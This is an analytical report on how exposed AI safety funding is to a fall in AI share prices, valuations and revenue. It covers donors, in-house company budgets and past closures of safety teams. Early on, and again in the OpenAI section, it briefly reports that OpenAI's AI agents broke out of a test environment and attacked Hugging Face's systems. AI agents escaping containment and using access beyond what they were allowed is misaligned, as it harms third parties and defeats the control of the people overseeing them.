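# How exposed AI safety funding is to a fall in the AI market

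## Who pays for AI safety work and how a market downturn could reach it

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, detect when a system is hiding something, and limit the damage if it misbehaves anyway. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. Both groups work at the companies that train the leading models, independent nonprofits, universities, start-ups and a few government institutes. Much of their money comes, directly or indirectly, from the technology industry, and increasingly from the AI industry itself. A large and lasting fall in the AI market could therefore shrink the budget for this work. How much it would shrink depends on what the funders own and how they respond to losses.

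A fall in technology shares could indirectly reduce funding for the people who investigate AI failures. One such group is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against the people who run them. OpenAI called it in, along with other outside analysts, in July 2026, after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood depends on donations. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it received a $36m grant in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, whose money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

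What such groups buy is mainly researchers' time and computing power. Researchers have become expensive. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that some of the people he was trying to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. Experiments on large models also need rented processors or paid access to the models, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes staff encouraging strong grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. (A slump that put AI engineers out of work would presumably bring those salaries down, which would offset part of any cut.)

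Other money goes out in small grants to individuals and new organisations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders kept by the grant platform Manifund, lists 1,181 "rapid grants" from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which average about $3,000 each. Coefficient's $160m grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, is at the other extreme.

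### How the money arrives

Companies that train leading general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, pay their own safety researchers out of their general budgets, and tallies of grants leave that spending out. Technology companies also support outside researchers, often in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In-kind support may hold up better than cash in a slump, since idle processors cost little to lend.

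Donors are the main source of external funding, which is money from any source for safety work done outside the AI companies. Their wealth is largely in technology shares and cryptocurrency, and it passes through several intermediaries before reaching a researcher. For instance, once Coefficient Giving's staff have approved a grant, the organisation formally recommends it to an outside funding partner rather than paying it from an endowment of its own. The largest partner is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Other donors supplied over $200m of the more than $1bn that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. A fall in share prices therefore affects payrolls only after at least two decisions, because the donor decides how much to give this year and the grantmakers decide who goes without funding.

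Investors are the third source of funding. They buy stakes in start-ups that sell safety products, such as testing and monitoring tools, and expect a return. Halcyon Futures, which also makes grants, usually invests up to $5m in a company, but sometimes much more.

Governments also pay for some research, but sometimes they do so jointly with the industry. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27m from several backers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

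### Four kinds of downturn

People speak of "an AI crash" as one event. It could be any of four, and they need not arrive together.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, reported the price below that level on 25 November. A week later it was $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, came close to a bear market (a fall of 20% from its peak) before it rebounded. By 4 December AI shares were falling again, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Listed AI shares can also move in different directions. On 25 November shares in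 the companies that supply AI infrastructure fell while Anthropic's rose, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*.

A one-week fall in the market does not change research budgets, but a lasting one could, and it would affect donors first. Some would lose money they have not yet been able to give. Many Anthropic employees, for example, cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

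Private valuations are the prices investors put on companies that aren't listed on a stock market. OpenAI is the important case, since it may not list until 2027. A private valuation can look steady for months because nobody has traded shares at a new price. A fall in these valuations would first hit the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and any employees who plan to donate unlisted shares.

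When venture funding, the new money invested in young companies, becomes scarce, safety start-ups suffer first, because many young companies spend more than they earn and need new investment every year or two. The shortage may have little effect on donors.

Revenue is what customers pay for AI, and a fall in it would first strain the AI companies' own budgets, including the pay of their safety staff. Share prices, private valuations and venture funding can fall even when revenue does not. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. If investors decided that 20 times was enough, the founders' and employees' holdings would lose half their value even if sales stayed the same. Revenue is much less likely to fall on its own. Investors pay 40 times sales because they expect sales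 to grow, so a real fall in revenue would probably lower share prices, private valuations and venture funding too.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asked a handful of people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their "valuation/revenue" within two years. The question doesn't separate the two measures. One person passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, but this is little more than a hunch. Another suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. TNW argues instead that the money would shrink just as the case for outside scrutiny grew stronger.

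Which view is right depends on the kind of downturn. If revenue collapsed because AI products had disappointed, that would be some evidence that the danger was further off. A fall in share prices caused by higher interest rates wouldn't be, and this is the case to worry about, because models would go on improving, perhaps a little more slowly, with fewer people paid to check them.

### Exposure and pass-through

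Exposure is how much safety spending would fall for a given fall in AI asset prices or revenue. It depends partly on what funders own and partly on how they react. Pass-through measures their reaction as the percentage fall in spending divided by the percentage fall in the wealth or revenue that funds it.

A hypothetical donor has $1bn, with 60% of it in AI shares, and gives $50m a year to safety research. Its payout rate, the share of assets given away in a year, is 5%. If AI shares halve in value and everything else holds steady, the donor loses $300m, or 30% of its assets. It could then keep its payout rate at 5% and cut grants to $35m a year, or keep giving $50m and raise the rate to about 7%.

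- If the donor keeps to 5%, giving drops to $35m. That is a 30% cut on a 30% loss, a pass-through of 1.
- If the donor trims giving to $44m, the cut is 12% and the pass-through is 0.4.
- If the donor holds giving at $50m, the pass-through is zero, and the payout rate rises to about 7%.
- If the donor takes fright and gives $25m, the pass-through is about 1.7.

The percentage cut in a donor's grants equals the percentage fall in the price of AI assets, times the share of the donor's wealth held in them, times the pass-through, which is the percentage cut in grants for each 1% fall in wealth. Diversifying lowers the share held in AI assets. A promise to keep grants steady lowers the pass-through but runs down the fortune sooner.

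Forecasts of giving often include an unstated assumption about pass-through. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projected about $37bn a year in new philanthropy, for all causes, by applying a 10% payout rate to about $370bn of AI wealth. A fixed payout rate means that giving rises and falls by the same percentage as wealth, which is a pass-through of 1. TNW relies on that projection when it calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair description of the money that may be coming if donors do give a fixed percentage. It fits today's grants less well, since most of them still come from an older fortune.

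### The present scale of external funding

Manifund published these figures on 1 November 2026. The last column gives the basis for each 2026 figure, and it varies a good deal.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its stated allocation to catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; in June it was finalising over $130m |
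| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target from a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan; over $60m mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
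| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |
| Sum of the rows | about $570m | about $1,850m | |

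The figures in the 2026 column are expectations. Over a third of the total, $650m, comes from four rows (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) that are based on targets, ceilings or guesswork. If those four amounts were half as large, the total would be about $1.5bn, still far above 2025. Some of the money also goes to work outside AI safety research, narrowly defined. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biological defences and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare.

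Some rows overlap because funders give to one another. Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2m into Lightcone Commons. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture, and the amounts it names are small. It matters more for exposure that several of the thirteen funders depend on the same donors. Besides funding Coefficient, Moskovitz is paying for $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, is paying for the other $34m, and both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. Funding has therefore diversified less than the fall in Coefficient's share of the total, from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, would suggest.

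Most of this money is new. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expected to pass $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. As late as March, Berger had warned in his letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. A few people can decide to triple this budget in a year, so it can presumably fall as fast. Even a return to the 2025 level would be a cut of about 65%. Multi-year grants would soften the effect of a cut, since some of the 2026 commitments pay for later work. For example, Redwood is to receive more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is to receive $68m over three.

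Some of this growth is preparation for donations that have not yet arrived. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Coefficient Giving says it is planning for a possible wave of new donations and is building a larger field now so that organisations will be ready to use them. This seems sensible, because hiring takes time. But it also means that a downturn could hurt safety groups even if their present donors lost no money, because the groups would have hired staff in expectation of new donations that might never come.

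Coefficient's totals do not match its public grants database, which showed $324m for its entire AI fund in 2025, less than the $351m it reports for three areas of AI work. (Manifund's $409m also includes a second fund, for global catastrophic risks more generally.) The main reason is the delay in publishing grants, which means a cut would show up in the database months late. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries usually appear within a few months of a grant, but some wait for the grantee's own announcement, a few never appear because publicity could harm the recipient, and one entry may cover several similar grants. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it normally makes a grant public only after paying it. The gap is wide in 2026. By early November, the two funds' entries for the year came to about $287m, less than Coefficient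 had committed in August alone, and the $160m for Resolution was still missing.

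## Safety research carried out and paid for inside AI companies

Manifund's totals exclude researchers employed by AI companies, who may do as much safety work as everyone else in the field combined. This comparison is uncertain because outsiders mostly have to guess how many people each company has working on safety and what they cost. The result also differs depending on whether one counts staff, papers or money.

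### How much of the field is in-house

People count AI safety staff by checking team pages, professional profiles and the author lists of papers, then judging who works in the field. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full-time across the whole field, about 600 of them in technical roles.

The number of technical safety researchers at AI companies is harder to estimate. Guesses from around 2023 put the number of safety researchers at 5 to 20 each for DeepMind and OpenAI, and 10 to 40 for Anthropic, which then had 164 employees. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Safety researchers almost certainly make up a smaller share of its workforce than the earlier 6% to 24%, since a company that grows thirtyfold also hires many salespeople, lawyers and product engineers.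 At the earlier share, Anthropic would now have between 320 and 1,300 safety researchers. Even at 3%, it would have about 160, more than a quarter of McAleese's technical total for the year before.

The definition of safety research is the main source of bias in estimates of how many technical safety staff work inside AI companies. An engineer who builds a filter to stop a chatbot from helping with weapons is doing safety work, but that work is closer to running a product than to research. Companies have an incentive to count that engineer, and sceptics have an incentive not to. A fair guess is that a third of all technical safety staff work inside companies on a narrow definition, though the share could easily be more than half on a broad one.

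The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development among those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count stops there, and it can't be turned into the companies' share of all safety research because the institute did not count the output of universities and nonprofits in the same way. Counts of papers probably understate the companies' contribution, since a company may keep a result to itself if it would help a rival or expose a weakness in a product. They also give a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that used thousands of processors.

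The most important measure of exposure is how much companies spend on safety research, since a downturn would reduce that spending. The older method of estimating it was to guess the size of each team, multiply by typical pay, and roughly double the result to cover benefits, offices and other costs. One such estimate, made before 2025, came to about $32m a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller British company. This was roughly a quarter of the field's funding at the time.

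The method no longer works, because it underestimates spending on computing power. Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9bn in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433m in all of 2023. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $29bn. If slightly more than half of that goes to research, researchers of all kinds will have used about $15bn of computing power.

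That $15bn covers training new models as well as safety experiments. The table below shows safety spending at several possible shares of that total, compared with the roughly $1.85bn that outside funders expect to give in 2026.

| Safety's assumed share of Anthropic's research computing | Cost in 2026 | Anthropic's part of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150m | 8% |
| 5% | $750m | 29% |
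| 10% | $1.5bn | 45% |
| 20% | $3bn | 62% |

The last row is probably too high for any company today. It uses the share that OpenAI promised to one safety team in 2023, out of the computing power it had secured by then. But at 5%, Anthropic would still be spending more on safety research than any outside funder except Coefficient Giving. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent the same amount, the three companies would account for about 55% of the field's money, even without counting salaries. So more than half of the money is probably in-house, though I put little weight on the exact figure.

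Companies' share of safety spending is larger than their share of the work, because they pay much more per researcher. If an in-house researcher costs three times as much as one at a nonprofit, companies could account for half of the spending but only a quarter of the researchers. Cutting a dollar from a company's safety payroll would then remove about a third as much labour as cutting a dollar from a nonprofit's.

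### What companies give to outsiders

Companies' gifts to researchers elsewhere are small by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10m. The fund awarded most of this in 2024 and 2025 and named its latest grantees in December 2025. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects. This happened during a boom, so corporate giving can evidently decline even when the AI market has not fallen.

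Newer gifts tend to come with conditions. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5m fund in September 2026. Part of the support is the time of experts on its own platform, and only institutions in the US and Britain can apply. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and two other funders together offered up to $10m for research on the safety of many AI systems interacting. The UK Alignment Project doesn't publish what each backer gave, so the AI companies' share of its £27m could be large or small.

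Nvidia's pledge of computing power for British research, which it announced in October 2026, is by far the largest, averaging $50m a year. The effect of a slump would depend on whether Nvidia promised a number of processor hours or a dollar value. If the price of renting processors halved, a pledge of hours would still cover the same experiments, while a pledge of dollars would cover twice as many. Either way, the researchers would be better off than if Nvidia had given them shares.

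If one year of Nvidia's pledge and all of the Mercor fund, the joint call and the Alignment Project were paid out in a single year, they would total about $100m, or roughly 5% of what outside funders expect to give in 2026. Losing all of it would badly hurt particular university groups but wouldn't change the size of the field much. The loss of company money wouldn't affect some funders at all. The Astralis Foundation, for example, accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

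Companies also offer help that is hard to price. They offer outside researchers fellowships, which typically include a stipend, a mentor and some computing power, and companies such as Thinking Machines Lab give out credits for their own services. Access to models may be worth more than any of this. Researchers need the developer's permission to study a model before its release, and donors cannot provide that access.

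Granting such access costs a company little, so a shortage of money is a weak reason to withdraw it. Fear of leaks or lawsuits would be a stronger one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus (the S-1) as suggesting that Anthropic, for one, is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company.

### Where a safety team's budget comes from

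A safety team inside an AI company has little or no income of its own. The company pays for it with money from customers and investors, and managers decide how many of the company's processors it may use.

Until recently, investors largely funded Anthropic's safety team. The company had an operating loss of more than $8bn in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that when Anthropic raised another $65bn in May 2026, it listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) among the uses of the money, alongside computing power and products.

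By the first half of 2026, revenue from customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs. Nolan reported that the company had revenue of $16.3bn and an operating loss of $693m in that period, and that its operations brought in $3.9bn more cash than they used. The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7bn, but most of that is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, which took no cash away from research.

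Anthropic also had $122bn in cash and short-term investments before its listing, which observers expected to add another $100bn, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies quarterly costs of about $15bn. At that rate, $122bn would cover two years of costs with no revenue. A fall in the share price alone would therefore not force Anthropic to cut its safety team or other spending for some time.

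A fall in revenue is more worrying, because much of Anthropic's future spending is fixed. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630bn in total. Anthropic is committed to $441bn of that (70%), even if it has no use for the capacity. The committed amount is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue is also fairly concentrated. Nearly half comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

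Anthropic's finances have already tightened slightly. Revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, while spending on computing grew by roughly 75% (the two quarterly figures come from different sources and may not cover quite the same items). The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 11%. Anthropic has enough cash that this is not dangerous, but Josh You estimates that its computing bill is quadrupling each year. If that continues, the bill will soon exceed the company's savings unless revenue or investment grows with it.

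OpenAI has depended far more on new capital. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn, according to audited figures reported in the press and cited in the newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue covered 38% of costs, so without investors OpenAI would have had to cut spending by about 60% once its cash ran out, and no safety team could count on being spared. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. That may help in a crisis, since Microsoft has some reason as a shareholder to accept late payment, but if Microsoft withdrew its support, OpenAI could lose both a trusted investor and a major supplier.

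Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, which made a profit of more than $100bn in 2024, chiefly from advertising. Alphabet doesn't need to sell shares to pay DeepMind's researchers, so a crash in AI valuations would affect them only if Alphabet's managers decided to spend less on AI. Meta's researchers are in much the same position. But such units have no investors or prospectus of their own, so their parent companies can shrink them quietly, even in a good year for AI. A slump in advertising could also hurt them even if AI were thriving.

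#### Processors and shares as part of the budget

Even at a rich company, safety researchers compete for processors with colleagues who are training the next model and with paying customers. The price of losing customers is steep. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent less than $3bn on the computing that served them, and they paid $16.3bn, so each dollar of that computing brought in at least $5.50. When demand exceeds capacity, a safety experiment that uses a dollar's worth of processors could cost the company several dollars in lost sales. (The $5.50 is an average, and the next customer in the queue would probably bring in less.)

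In a slump, the queue for processors would disappear, and a company would lose little by lending idle ones to its own safety team or to outsiders, unless it could rent them out. Computing power for safety research might then become easier to get while money for salaries became scarcer. I think this is the most underrated point in the companies' favour, but it depends on managers not giving the idle processors to the people training the next model.

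AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which also exposes their safety budgets to the market. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693m over six months, but a profit of $1.6bn excluding stock-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity, so those items came to about $2.3bn. A fall in the share price makes employees poorer even if the company doesn't cut their pay. Some might leave, although rival AI companies' shares would be falling too.

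Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined because of its safety mission might leave if they felt the company no longer lived up to it, which gives it a reason to be careful with them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This allows directors to protect safety research at shareholders' expense, but it doesn't set a minimum budget. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right, but the filing was written to sell shares, so it is a poor guide to what managers would do in a crisis.

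### What a 30% cut would do

Suppose a company spends $10bn a year, including $200m on its safety team ($80m for people and $120m for computing power). It then has to cut total spending by 30%, to $7bn. It could treat the safety team in any of three ways. Pass-through here compares the team's cut with the company's.

| Treatment | Safety budget | Share of company spending | Left for computing if nobody loses their job | Pass-through |
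|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in proportion | $140m | 2.0% | $60m | 1 |
| Protected | $200m | 2.9% | $120m | 0 |
| Cut first, by 60% | $80m | 1.1% | Nothing | 2 |

Even under the proportional cut, if the company keeps all of its safety researchers, it has half as much money for their experiments.

If the company protected the safety team's budget, it would have to cut its other spending by 30.6% instead of 30%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Abolishing the team would supply less than 7% of the savings the company needs. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for cutting safety first. Managers who did so would more likely want the team's people and processors for something else, or fewer objections to a release.

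Contracts that the company can't cancel would change the result. Suppose they make up $5bn of the original $10bn and include the safety team's computing power. The whole $3bn of savings must then come from the other $5bn, a 60% cut. If every department takes the same cut, the safety team's staff budget falls from $80m to $32m, while its $120m of computing power stays the same. If pay didn't change, the team would lose three in five of its researchers, and those who remained would each have two and a half times as much computing power. How much research they could do would depend on how much of their former colleagues' work AI models could take over.

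## What AI companies did with safety teams when money or competition pressed

Closing a safety team saves an AI company very little money, yet technology companies have closed or broken up at least eight such teams since 2022. Most of these companies were making large profits or raising large sums at the time. The table lists those cases and three others: a closure that OpenAI disputes, a round of lay-offs across Meta's AI division, and departures from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

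| Date | Team | Size | Company's finances | Stated reason | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Revenue slipping, still profitable | A move to more issue-specific work | Most expected similar work elsewhere in Meta, without a guarantee |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | About 17 | Losing over $4m a day, according to Musk | Losses | Nearly all lost their jobs |
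| Mar 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | 7, down from 30 in 2020 | $72bn profit in the year to June | Company-wide lay-offs | The last seven lost their posts; most of the others had moved teams in October 2022 |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | No figure | $39bn profit in 2023 | To bring staff closer to products | Most joined the generative AI product team |
| Jan 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | No figure | $74bn profit in 2023 | To scale up the work | Leader left; most reviewers moved to trust and safety |
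| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | No figure | Loss-making, but raised $6.6bn that October | To spread safety work across research | Both leaders left; others changed teams or left |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | No figure | Had just raised $6.6bn | Reorganisation as its head left | Moved to other teams |
| Oct 2025 | Meta, AI division (all research, not just safety) | About 600 posts out of 3,600 | Highly profitable, spending heavily on data centres | Faster decisions | Lost their posts, but could apply for others at Meta |
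| Jan 2026 | xAI, safety | Reportedly two or three for most of 2025 | Raised $20bn that month | None | Three people left |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | Revenue growing fast | Routine reorganisation | Moved to other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (closure disputed) | No figure | About $40bn annualised revenue | Closer integration with research | Work moved into existing teams |

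Several of these teams did not do AI safety research in the narrow sense. Twitter's group looked for bias in the site's software, and Microsoft's advised product designers on possible harms. Twitter also didn't train leading models. These cases are still relevant because the teams, like safety researchers, earned no revenue and sometimes had to object to more powerful colleagues' plans.

### Cuts made to save money

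Twitter is the only company in the table that was clearly short of money. Musk bought it in October 2022, partly with about $13bn of debt, and within days he dismissed roughly half of its 7,500 employees. The ethics team lost about 16 of its 17 members, or 94%. Using the company-wide cut of roughly 50% as a proxy for the fall in revenue gives a pass-through of about 1.9.

Musk's closure of Twitter's ethics team is weaker evidence that safety is cut first than it looks, because he also got rid of the human rights and accessibility teams and most of the communications staff. The ethics team may have fared no worse than other groups that brought in no revenue. Musk was also a new owner who disliked much of what the previous managers had been doing, so he might have closed the team even if Twitter had been profitable.

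Whether Microsoft cut its AI ethics and safety staff more deeply than the rest of its workforce depends on which employees one counts. The company announced 10,000 lay-offs in January 2023, about 4.5% of its workforce, and in March it eliminated its seven-person ethics and society team. The cut was 100% for that team alone. But in May 2023 Microsoft counted 129 other employees working full-time on responsible AI, its term for a broad range of work on fairness, safety and compliance. If the seven lost posts are included in that larger group, the cut was about 5%, close to the company-wide rate.

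The same problem affects the whole table. A small team is usually either kept or abolished, so any list of closures will show cuts of close to 100%. Journalists don't report on a safety team that shrank by 4% when its company shrank by 5%. A fair test would follow every safety employee at a company through a round of lay-offs, but no company has published those figures.

Of the companies that train leading models, Meta came closest to a downturn, in 2022. Its revenue fell year on year for three quarters in a row, and its shares lost about 64% of their value over the year. In September it closed its Responsible Innovation team, which did safety-related work, two months before it laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its workforce. But Meta still made a profit of $23bn that year, its annual revenue fell by only 1%, and growth returned early in 2023. It also offered the team's members a chance to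 find other jobs at the company, which a firm running out of cash might not have done.

No leading AI company has yet gone through a long fall in revenue or in the capital available to it. The cases can therefore show how managers treat safety teams when they want to move faster or simplify an organisation, but not how much a company would cut if its income fell by half and stayed there. The only distressed firm available for estimating pass-through at AI companies wasn't an AI company.

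### Competition and the Superalignment pledge

Competition has probably harmed safety teams more than shortage of money has. When Microsoft first shrank its ethics and society team, in October 2022, an executive told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft could easily have afforded to keep thirty people, but they were an obstacle to a fast launch, or at least their managers thought they could do without them.

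The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that it never got close to the promised 20%.

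Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it was smaller than it sounded. Suppose the computing power secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units, and the company used 100 units in the first year. The team's 20 units, spread evenly, would come to 5 units a year. OpenAI's total capacity has since roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the team's share of the company's computing would have been:

- 5% in the first year
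- 1.7% in the second
- 0.6% in the third
- 0.2% in the fourth.

(If the promise meant 20 units every year, which is a more generous reading, the share would still have fallen from 20% to less than 1%.)

A promise of a fixed quantity of computing power has the opposite effect in a slump. If the company's capacity shrank, the same 5 units would become a larger share of it, and the safety team would be better protected than other teams, provided the company kept its promise. OpenAI did not keep this one when its capacity was tripling every year, which is about the easiest time to do so.

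The closure also led to a wider loss of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told Fortune (2024) that people working on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". Many of those who left stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1bn in September 2024. A general downturn would make both moves much harder, since rivals would hire less and investors would be slower to put $1bn into a company with no product.

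OpenAI did not do any of this for lack of money. It raised $6.6bn five months after it closed the team and another $40bn in 2025, at that time the largest private funding round on record. The case is good evidence that a safety team can lose its budget in a boom, but little evidence of what would happen in a downturn.

Companies have also weakened written safety policies under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on when to hold back a model. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic wasn't short of money, having raised $30bn that same month.

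A downturn could ease this pressure or add to it. If every company had less capital, rivals would train new models more slowly, and managers would have less reason to fear losing their lead by testing carefully for safety. But companies struggling to survive might take more risks to win the remaining customers. The first effect seems more likely if the fall hits all the companies about equally, and the second if some still have wealthy parent companies.

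### Reorganisations and disputes at OpenAI

As far as outsiders can tell, most of OpenAI's later closures moved people around without reducing their number. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred all seven members of the team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI benefit all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by August.

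In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation as the second in less than two years to make the company's safety organisation report to a research leader.

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, is harder to classify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, shortly after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports in an update that OpenAI denied this. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biological and cyber, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin objects that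 no single team now looks at all the risks together.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would produce "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is a reasonable argument, since safety staff who work alongside the people training a model may find problems sooner. But the change also makes future cuts harder to detect. Reporters find out within weeks when a company abolishes a separate team, but outsiders may never learn that it has gradually given other work to forty safety specialists scattered across ten teams.

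A shortage of money was not the obvious reason here either. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40bn in August, more than 66% higher than at the end of 2025. But the company was preparing for a stock market listing that might value it at around $1tn, and it may have wanted to look simple and fast to investors. That is a financial motive of a sort, and it is strongest when share prices are high.

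Safety teams have also lost people through personal conflict. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called a breach of trust. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also reports the researchers' warning that safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns. The dispute was about conduct, and the company did not present the firings as a way to save money. But if the warning is right, the damage could be greater than the loss of three salaries, because OpenAI would still be paying researchers who had stopped raising concerns.

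### Teams that grew, and what protects them

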